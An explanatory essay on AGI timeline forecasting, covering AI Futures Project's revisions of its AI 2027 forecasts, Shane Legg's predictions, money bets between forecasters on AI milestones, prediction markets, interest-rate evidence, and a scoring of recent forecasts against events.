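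Other newspapers, like the Washington Post, compared the old mode with newer medians. AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror had compared Kokotajlo's modal year of 2027 with the output of the group's new model, run with every parameter at its median. The newspapers attributed that output to Kokotajlo, but it came from Lifland's parameters, which the group's website showed by default. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and his modal year from 2027 to about 2028 or 2029.

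Some readers were annoyed that the title didn't represent the authors' median. One called the choice somewhat disingenuous and suggested 2029 or 2030 instead. This reader argued that if 2027 passed without AGI, the public would write the authors off and miss their point. Lifland replied that a modal year is fine as long as it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. He said the scenario was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view because giving one person the final say works better than design by committee. He conceded that he could reasonably have pushed for a date between Kokotajlo's view and his own.

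His reply fairly answers the charge of bad faith. It doesn't address the other complaint, that readers take a year in a title as a prediction. The group stressed its uncertainty in the original text, but it added the explanation about the mode more than seven months after publication, and several newspapers still got it wrong.

A detailed scenario can't be a median. Lifland gave the example of a very surprising event with a 3% chance each month. A writer who always writes what is most likely to happen next month will leave it out, though the chance of at least one such event between April 2025 and the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or 63%. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more strange events.

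### From parameters to a distribution

In December 2025 the group replaced its original forecasting model with the AI Futures Model. The new model calculates effective compute over time from projections of training compute and research labour. It then estimates when effective compute will be high enough for an Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. In the model, AI speeds up coding and later takes over "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, and both make effective compute grow faster. Each run produces one date for each milestone. The program repeats the run many times, each time drawing new parameter values from the ranges an author considers plausible. A milestone's cumulative probability for a given date is the share of runs in which it has arrived by then.

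A run with every parameter at its median can give a quite different date from the median of all the runs. The medians of successive stages also don't generally add up to the median of the total. Suppose a project has two independent stages, and each takes one year with 60% probability and ten years with 40%. The median for each stage is one year, but the chance that both are short is only 36%, so the median for the whole project is 11 years. There is a smaller mismatch in the forecasts Lifland gave in his AXRP interview. His medians were about 2032 for AC and 2035 for TED-AI, three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

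The hardest parameter to set has been the level of effective compute that AC requires. The group first based it on METR's time horizon, which measures AI by the length of the programming tasks it can complete, counted in the time they take a human expert. Lifland puts 90% on this trend being "superexponential", with each doubling taking less effective compute than the last. If effective compute grows steadily, the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before, then infinitely many doublings take

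d ÷ (1 − r) months.

If d is four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months when r is 0.9 and after 400 months when r is 0.99. Lifland set r mostly by intuition, asking himself how much harder it is to go from one length of task to another, and gave a little weight to fitting past data. Much of the forecast's width therefore reflects his uncertainty about r, which nobody has measured well.

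For this reason Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods that August. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

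Other defensible inputs give very different dates. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 something like a lower bound for present uplift, and starting from that value delays AC to spring 2030. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4, and the group inferred a doubling time of about three and a half months from the company's surveys. Those two figures put AC in spring 2027.

All three methods gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters without calculating the results, and he took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. It is a weak reason, because he chose the inputs for all three methods, and the methods share much of the same model. A mistake in the shared part would affect all three dates. AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might have favoured parameters that confirmed their existing views.

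The authors then adjust the model's output using their own judgement. In August Kokotajlo moved AC one month earlier and narrowed his distribution slightly. Lifland moved it later, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He had also gone later than the model in 2025, when the old version gave December 2028 for a similar milestone and he gave 2030, and he now thinks 2030 was closer. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's forecast was overconfident. He lowered the probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, which almost doubled the probability of AC arriving after January 2035.

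In August the group also decided that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but the group hadn't thought much about this, and some members' forecasts did not allow for it. Readers who want the overall probability need to account for a slowdown themselves. For example, someone who gives TED-AI a 50% chance before 2028 on the group's assumption, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, would give it 40% overall.

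### Grading *AI 2027*

The group also checks its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measure's actual change with the change predicted in the scenario, and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July. In August, AI Futures Project gave a range of roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are averaged.

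The single figure covers very different results. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion around four months later than predicted. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace if the prediction is taken from a central run of the 2025 model, or 0.66 times if it is taken from the graph the group originally published, which contained an error. The descriptions of early coding agents proved quite accurate. The scenario also predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026. The group has not heard of this happening and thinks it would have if it had.

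The group estimated when AC would arrive by dividing the scenario's waiting time by the pace of progress, which gave mid-2027 or early 2028. For example, something 20 months into the scenario would arrive after 27 months at 75% of the scenario's pace and after 33 months at 60%. The method assumes a constant pace, but in February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the pace to drop as growth in compute and hiring slowed. The authors also graded their own work, although they published the underlying numbers.

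In August the authors called public awareness of AI their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no progress. AI's speedup of AI research was also far behind the scenario, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the scenario's start. Three months later they concluded that it was five months ahead.

### The revision of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic caused this reversal. METR had estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. A company with an SAR would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without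 AI. On 10 November, all the authors wrote that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

That range shows how much the authors disagree, not an interval around a date. An author at 65% has a median in 2027 or earlier, while an author at 35% has a median in 2028 or later, so the authors as a group did not predict TED-AI for 2027.

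The authors used several quick methods to estimate when SAR would arrive. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave a date between July and September 2027, and extending the speedups that researchers reported for their own work gave mid-2028. They also ran the AI Futures Model unchanged and kept only the simulated runs that matched an acceleration of 1.7 in November. The median date in those runs was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a match with a lower figure for May.

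Even in Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the group's model forecasts from August, fewer than 4% of runs had an acceleration of at least 1.7 in November. The filtered forecast depends entirely on those runs, which combine unusual parameter values that the authors had least reason to examine closely.

One surprise at the 4% level makes it more likely that the August distribution was too narrow, but doesn't prove it, because a good forecaster should be surprised at that level once in 25 times. Suppose a reader in August thought there was a 10% chance that the model was much too narrow, and that a suitably wide one would have given this acceleration a 20% chance. Seeing the acceleration happen would raise the reader's 10% to about 36%. The miss looks worse because the authors were forecasting less than three months ahead and had just written that they felt somewhat more confident.

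But the 1.7 is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration was 1.3, and 80% of that, on a logarithmic scale, is about 1.2. The August model must have been more likely to produce 1.2 than 1.7. Filtering the runs on 1.7 treats a rough estimate as a measurement, which makes both the surprise and the revision look larger than the evidence warrants.

The group's distributions for arrival dates did better. In the January forecast that Ord discusses for Forethought, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for TED-AI already included 2027, and Lifland recalled that Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 20% chance by the end of that year. A rise from 20% to around 50% is a big change, but readers could have prepared for it if they had looked at the full distribution rather than remembering only "2030".

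### Tadepalli and Mowshowitz on the revision

Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026) then argued that people were reading too much into them. He writes that METR studied AI that does AI research, and that its evidence can't settle whether such AI would soon match experts in every other field. People with long timelines mostly doubt the step from AI research to other fields, because AI may lack data from those fields. The AI Futures Model assumes a close link between the two. Lifland told AXRP that reaching full coding automation quickly would suggest that later milestones also need less compute and fewer algorithmic advances. Patel and Kokotajlo had disagreed about much the same link in June 2025.

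Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli reports that, in a model of Greenblatt's, doubling the growth of experimental compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

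He then tested the reported speedups by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. If AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times faster, as he had supposed in his own explainer, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. He suspects the researchers would reject this. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speedup of about 1.3, which would raise overall progress by only 10–12%.

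Multiplying Tadepalli's two effects gives 1.24 × 1.12, or about 1.4, which is well below METR's central estimate of 2 but above the 1.3 that METR would not have found surprising. The OpenAI question compared new AI with slightly older AI, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher. His calculation is a good reason to distrust a sevenfold speedup, but it doesn't show that the acceleration is small.

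His other evidence is that Google DeepMind's new Gemini models have caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If better internal AI now determined which company leads, a company with weaker internal models shouldn't have been able to catch up. He grants that Google DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

Tadepalli summarizes the November forecast as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, which overstates what the group predicted. Lifland defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median human. TED-AI only has to match the best human, and Lifland expects getting from there to superintelligence to take some time.

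In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the revision but thinks some people are taking it too far. He puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 not far below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He notes that small changes in how fast an exponential process accelerates can change the date dramatically. He wants plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

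Mowshowitz also complained that the revision was late. OpenAI and Anthropic had already been describing their internal progress, and he asked what people had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic. Anyone who expects next month's report to shorten their timeline should shorten it now, because a forecast should already include the news its author expects. The group can reply that it had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration METR found. In that case it had misread the earlier evidence, which was his complaint.

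### Shane Legg's 2028

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has kept to nearly the same date for much longer. In December 2009, he wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that for the past ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He had now worked out a distribution with a mode still at about 2025, a mean of 2028 and a 90% region from 2018 to 2036. He explained that the probability he gave to the 2030s pulled the mean up. He also predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it.

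Legg later described the curve as lognormal. A lognormal curve that starts at the end of 2009 and has this mode and mean has a sigma of about 0.35, much narrower than the example with a sigma of 0.8, and a median of about the end of 2026. Carl Shulman immediately challenged that narrowness in a comment under the post. He wrote that if people with similar knowledge gave very different dates, Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong before putting 90% probability on an 18-year range. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted they were quite likely a biased selection.

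In 2011, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. This made 2028 his median, whereas it had been the mean of his 2009 forecast. These probabilities also left a 10% chance of arrival after 2050 or never, while the lognormal curve from 2009 leaves less than 1%. Yet at the end of 2011 he said his prediction was unchanged and again described it as lognormal with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. He was giving two forecasts that shared the year 2028 but had very different tails.

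Losey (2023) reports in *Shane Legg's Vision* that Legg reaffirmed the 50% chance by 2028 in an interview with Patel. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he later applied the figure to a more specific milestone, an AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. He expects "full AGI", which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years later. His 50% is in the middle of AI Futures Project's 35–65% range for TED-AI, but TED-AI is much closer to his full AGI, so his forecast is much less bullish than the group's.

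Legg's forecast is less consistent than it looks. If he had kept his 2009 probability distribution and learned only that AGI hadn't arrived by late November 2026, he would now give AGI about a 14% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 26% chance of arriving by the end of that year, and his median would be in 2031. To stay at 50%, he would need to have found the evidence since 2009 encouraging or adopted an easier milestone.

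## Bets made for money and how they turned out

A forecaster who repeats a date for years, as Legg has, can change the milestone without anyone noticing. This is harder with a bet, because the bettors have to write down the milestone, the deadline, the odds and usually who will judge the outcome. Few people have made such bets on AI timelines, and most of the bets are still open.

### The offer of April 2022

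In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong gave more than a 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to stake up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven events would happen by the deadline:

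- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects.
- A developer trains one model with more than 10³⁰ calculations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion from a cloud provider.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level programming problems in a set called APPS, with one try at each.
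- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot washes dishes, unloads the dishwasher and stacks the dishes in a cabinet, reliably and at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for 1 January 2026, or 3:1 in their favour for 1 January 2030. Someone taking the first bet had to believe there was at least a 50% chance that two or more of the events would happen in time, and someone taking the second had to believe the chance was at least 75%. Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on 2030.

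Barnett conceded both bets on 16 March 2023, Besiroglu did the same on 23 December, and both men paid. When Barnett conceded, he thought he hadn't lost yet but almost certainly would. He seems to have been right. Three years after the offer, AI had met the benchmark and mathematics conditions but not the robot or self-driving car conditions.

The MATH condition was the first to go wrong for Barnett. When he made the offer, the best score on the benchmark was 6.9%, and its creators had described it as difficult. Then a Google model did far better. Barnett downloaded the problems, apparently for the first time, and found that many of them (he later estimated 80%) only required putting numbers into a formula. The old record had also come from a version of GPT-2, which was a weak model even then. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, but moved his median for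 AGI forward by only a few years because he had learned more about the test than about AI.

One reader disagreed, arguing that if existing models could already solve most of MATH and nobody had noticed, that was a reason to expect AGI sooner. The reader offered to bet again at the same odds, replacing MATH with a test closer to what Barnett had thought MATH measured. Barnett declined because he didn't know of a better test and didn't want to be careless again.

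His later review found problems with nearly every other condition. Programs could pass the APPS checks without being correct. The existing trend in compute would easily meet the compute condition if it continued. Most human drivers cover well over 100,000 miles in their lives, so the Tesla condition was less demanding than it sounded. He still endorsed the dishwashing robot condition.

A more careful list might have lasted longer, but it would still have measured what AI can do, while Barnett had disagreed with the original post about how AI would affect the world. In a comment after conceding, he gave separate medians for the two. His median for an AI that does very well on college exams, the only one of these views that the bet tested, had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years. His median for an AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047, with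 a mode around 2034. He expected regulation, war or other setbacks to delay that transformation.

Barnett expected from the start to lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because at 3:1 odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. The odds also misled some readers, who took the offer as a sign that he secretly had short timelines.

### Money now, repayment if the world survives

Yudkowsky and Caplan's prepaid bet is about extinction, so we can learn little from it about when AGI will arrive. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid Yudkowsky $100 in early 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then, even if superintelligence arrived years earlier.

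Gregory Colbourn has made two similar bets. In 2024 he bet against Vasco Grilo, who puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028. In 2026 Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn agreed to pay back $500 plus inflation on 1 January 2030.

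The payer doubles their money in all three bets, but over very different periods:

| Bet | Time until repayment | Yearly return above inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Caplan | 13 years | 5.5% |
| Colbourn and Grilo | 3 years 8 months | 21% |
| Colbourn and Caplan | under 4 years | at least 19% |

With any prepaid bet, someone who only wants cash now would do better to borrow from a bank if that is cheaper. Caplan describes his bet with Yudkowsky as mainly a bet that interest rates after inflation will stay below 5.5%.

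This makes Colbourn's terms look poor, and several people told him so. He answered that banks won't lend to him because he has no stable income, and that he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise. He also gave about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay Grilo, which made his expected repayment equal to the €10,000. Grilo calculated that he would do better than the stock market if he could expect to receive at least 60% of the repayment, and he expected 90%.

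One critic thought it slightly bad for people to make bets that lose money on average, present them as statements of belief and hope that publicity for their cause makes up for the loss. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money but agreed that publicity was the main point. He wanted to show how seriously he took the risk, and would have preferred an opponent who dismissed it entirely. Helm-Burger had also said he wanted to convince people that he took his beliefs seriously. Wanting publicity is compatible with sincerity, but it makes the odds harder to interpret, because a bettor who values the attention at €5,000 will accept terms that are €5,000 worse.

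Grilo also has a standing offer in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*. He will pay $10,000, in January 2025 dollars, if Metaculus' question about superintelligence resolves unambiguously by the end of 2028, and he wins if it doesn't resolve by then. Grilo suspects that people have turned him down because they don't really believe in short timelines. A commenter replied that the terms are bad even for a selfish person who does believe in them. That person would get the money just as superintelligence arrived, when it might be worth much less, so a lack of takers is weak evidence about what people believe.

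In January 2026 another commenter, fergusq, warned against basing bets on Metaculus' definition of AGI. A system that clearly isn't AGI might meet every condition, which would favour people with short timelines, or the question might be too ambiguous to ever resolve, which would favour people with long ones. Grilo agreed, but pointed out that his offer uses the superintelligence question instead.

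### Wagers still open in December 2026

Five other bets have deadlines between 2027 and 2044. In the table, the believer is the side that expects more from AI. The third column gives that side's break-even probability, assuming no inflation.

| Believer and sceptic | Stakes | Probability needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and Marcus | $20,000 against $2,000 | 91% | end of 2027 |
| Barnett and Caplan | $500 each | 50% | 30 January 2029 |
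| Kurzweil and Kapor | $20,000 in all | 50% | end of 2029 |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen; Moll and Ho | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% | end of 2033 |
| Karnofsky and Caplan | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% | end of 2044 |

The first bet to end is between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks they agreed on in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Five of the tasks are to follow the plot and jokes of a new film, do the same for a novel, write accurate obituaries, master a new video game within hours, and write legal briefs without inventing cases. The others are to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turn mathematical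 proofs into a form a computer can check.

He can therefore miss two and still win. If the judges decide that AI still can't write the prize-worthy books and screenplays, he needs all the others, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. For that, he could cite a result like this autumn's solution of a Millennium Prize problem, but the judges would have to accept mathematics as science. They have broad discretion, and can count a task that nobody has bothered to do if it would be feasible at a modest cost.

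The odds are weaker evidence of the two men's beliefs than they seem. To break even, Brundage needs to be 91% confident of winning and Marcus only 9%, but the post includes a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Both men also pledged to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the bet only decides who chooses the charities. Early in 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

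Barnett's bet with Caplan looks much closer to a result, although it has two years left. After ChatGPT got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, he bet in *AI Bet!* that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by January 2029. Barnett paid his $500 in advance. Three months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the original exam, which was an A. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that a C that year and a B three years later wouldn't have surprised him. He didn't concede, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

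Caplan at first suspected that his blog post was in GPT-4's training data. But he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that the model scored 74 out of 90 on a different exam that autumn, which makes that explanation much less likely.

The oldest bet is over the Turing test, in which judges chat by text and try to tell a computer from people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by the end of 2029. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each spend two hours with one computer and two hours with each of three people. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median ranking for humanness must match or beat that of at least two of the people.

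This is much harder than fooling someone for a few minutes. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a weaker test in 2014, Kurzweil was unimpressed and didn't claim the money, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims. By October 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, opened by Barnett (2020), gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass by the deadline. The bet may settle well after a computer can pass, because whoever calls for an early test has to find the money to run it.

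The last two bets are about economic output, which is closer to what Barnett said he cared about in 2022. Holden Karnofsky wins his bet with Caplan if, in any year up to 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Quadrupling in twenty years would take average growth of 7.2% a year. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects AI to change the economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. Caplan is judging the bet himself and has promised to count production that official statistics miss, such as autonomous AIs building things in space.

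The largest bet began as an exchange on X in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) exclude a rebound from a recession and count only humans as people, in case official statistics ever include AIs in the population. Nobody has put money in escrow. The 20% break-even chance in the table also assumes that a dollar is worth as much in a boom as it would be otherwise. If it is worth half as much in a boom, MacAskill's side needs a 33% chance of winning to break even.

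### Patel's two milestones

Patel gave 2028 and 2032 as his 50/50 years but named no stakes or judge. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt replied under his Dwarkesh Podcast essay with their own dates, but neither proposed a wager. Mowshowitz was interested in taking the other side, but that doesn't seem to have led to a wager either.

Patel's first milestone, an AI that does his business's taxes from start to finish, has two years left. Douglas and Bricken's date for it, the end of 2026, is weeks away. The closest evidence comes from other messy office work. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings that AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a real shop and café where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and concludes that models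 still struggle with complex real-world tasks. Most of what Patel wants done is chasing suppliers and filing government forms. But MIT FutureTech also reports METR's finding that, within a few years, models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding, so failures in early 2026 are weak evidence about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2028.

Epoch AI ran the most direct test of whether models learn on the job by having them play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that there was little evidence they improved. The previous December, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) had noted that AI companies were paying for elaborate practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel, which he argued would be pointless if the models were about to learn such things for themselves. Patel is the only judge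 of his milestone, and in November 2026 he still said that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor, so the milestone hasn't been reached.

The terms of a written bet would also have to specify whether the AI must be commercially available. Greenblatt thought existing training methods could probably handle Patel's podcast chores, but no company offered them as an easy-to-use product. Under Marcus and Brundage's rules, a system could still count if it needed $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for a task. Patel wrote about hiring an AI editor, which suggests something he could simply buy.

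Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, so he presumably no longer puts the chance of an AI that learns on the job by 2032 at 50%. If he had signed a bet against its arrival by 2032, he would still be bound by it.

### Who bets, and which bets finish first

Large offers to bet often don't lead to a bet. Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk over his claims about AI in June 2022, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. The programmer Victor Taelin said he would bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 his company would have AGI, which he defined as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this forecast as false. On the Long Bets website, people register predictions for others to challenge. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern expected most of the forecasters there with profitable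 predictions to back out, delay or quibble over details.

Offers can also have so many conditions that they no longer match the disagreement. The writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a wager that the US economy would still look fairly normal on 14 February 2029. DeBoer wins only if every condition on a long list holds, so he could be right about the economy and still lose. For instance, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and no occupational category can have lost half its jobs. In *zeshen's shortform*, zeshen agreed with deBoer on everything except the occupations, because some categories are small enough to halve for other reasons.

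Believers in fast progress are ahead in the bets made so far. Barnett and Besiroglu lost to two people, but both bets used the same list of events, so they amount to one result. Another sceptic has nearly lost. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a forum user called Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. To win, he needs two of three things to happen, one of which is OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falling below $1.6 billion. That revenue had already reached about $20 billion a year. Remmelt had lowered his estimated chance of winning to about one in eight, below the one in six he needed to break even, but he stuck to the bet.

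This lead is less impressive than it looks, because most timeline bets can end early only if the believer wins. Suppose ten pairs of people each make a fair even-odds bet that a different milestone will arrive within ten years, and the chance of arrival is the same each year. After five years, about three believers will have won, and no sceptic can have won yet. Counting only finished bets at that point would make the sceptics look like much worse forecasters, even though the bets were fair.

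A small group of people also made many of the bets. Caplan made four of those described here, and Barnett bet against fast progress in April 2022 and for it in January 2023. Barnett's reasons for changing his mind are informative, but the wins and losses of such a small group can't show whether people with short timelines are generally better forecasters.

### Market prices

Prediction markets combine many people's opinions. In September 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 42% chance of AGI before 2029, according to *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a page that lists related markets. A month later, the median forecast for Metaculus' own AGI question was October 2033. The Manifold traders either expected faster progress or had an easier milestone in mind.

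Manifold also has markets on who will win these bets. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* shows that in February 2025 traders gave Caplan a 7% chance of beating Barnett, and gave Kurzweil's side a 63% chance of winning the Turing test bet. They still gave Barnett and Besiroglu a 2% chance of winning their 2030 bet, more than a year after both men had conceded.

These traders use play money, so they lose very little by being wrong. Real money would give them a better reason to be careful but would distort the price. If every trader gave AGI a 50% chance and expected a dollar to be worth half as much to them after AGI arrived, a ticket paying $1 on AGI would sell for only 33 cents.

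### What interest rates can reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish look at a much larger market and infer from low real interest rates that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. In standard theory, people are less willing to lend if they expect to be much richer or dead by the time they are repaid, because the money would matter less to them then. Borrowers therefore have to offer a higher rate.

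How much higher depends on what exactly the lenders expect. Suppose their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what they consume, they discount the future by 1% a year, and they expect consumption to grow by 2% a year. The real interest rate is then about 3%. MacAskill's bet has a break-even probability of 20% by the end of 2033, or roughly 3% a year. Here is what happens to the rate if lenders add a 3% yearly chance of different events:

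| Event with a 3% chance each year | Loan | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | any length | 3.0% |
| One year of 15% growth | one year | 3.4% |
| The start of lasting 15% growth | ten years | 4.4% |
| Human extinction | any length | 6.2% |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect extinction soon. They are much weaker evidence against a modest chance of a short boom, because the resulting rise of 0.4 percentage points would be easy to confuse with the effect of inflation fears or government borrowing.

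The argument also depends on people acting on their beliefs. Caplan wrote in 2026 that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he thinks anyone who took the prospect seriously would. Yet Colbourn tried to get a mortgage and failed, because the bank based its decision on his income rather than his assets. He wanted the money to campaign against AI, not to enjoy himself, and worried about the disgrace of failing to repay. If people who expect transformative AI can't borrow much, or don't want to, interest rates will mostly reflect everyone else's beliefs.

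## How recent AI forecasts scored against events

Few timeline bets have been settled, but forecasting panels also ask about test scores, revenue and other outcomes known within a year or two. In October 2026, Todd used such questions to score forecasts of the previous 18 months by superforecasters, AI researchers, the heads of AI companies and himself. Nearly everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. The main exception was company leaders, who were only slightly too optimistic.

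### Todd's comparison

Todd built the comparison around his own predictions, some from an article he wrote in March 2025 and others from LEAP, which he joined that August. He added a survey of AI researchers and some well-known public forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | 62 points by September |
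| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | at least 30 points |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | 1.7 points |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | at least 5 months |
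| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 | about 28 years |

Every error was an underestimate of AI progress. The first two rows understate the typical error, because Todd was more optimistic than most LEAP members on both tests. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

The last row looks much the worst, but a median year alone doesn't show how surprised the researchers should have been. They answered in December 2024, when 2054 was about 29 years away. Under a lognormal curve with that median and a sigma of 0.8, the chance of a solution within 21 months is about 1 in 5,000. With a wider curve, with a sigma of 1.5, it is 3%. As with the bets, this question can be scored so early only because the forecast was too slow.

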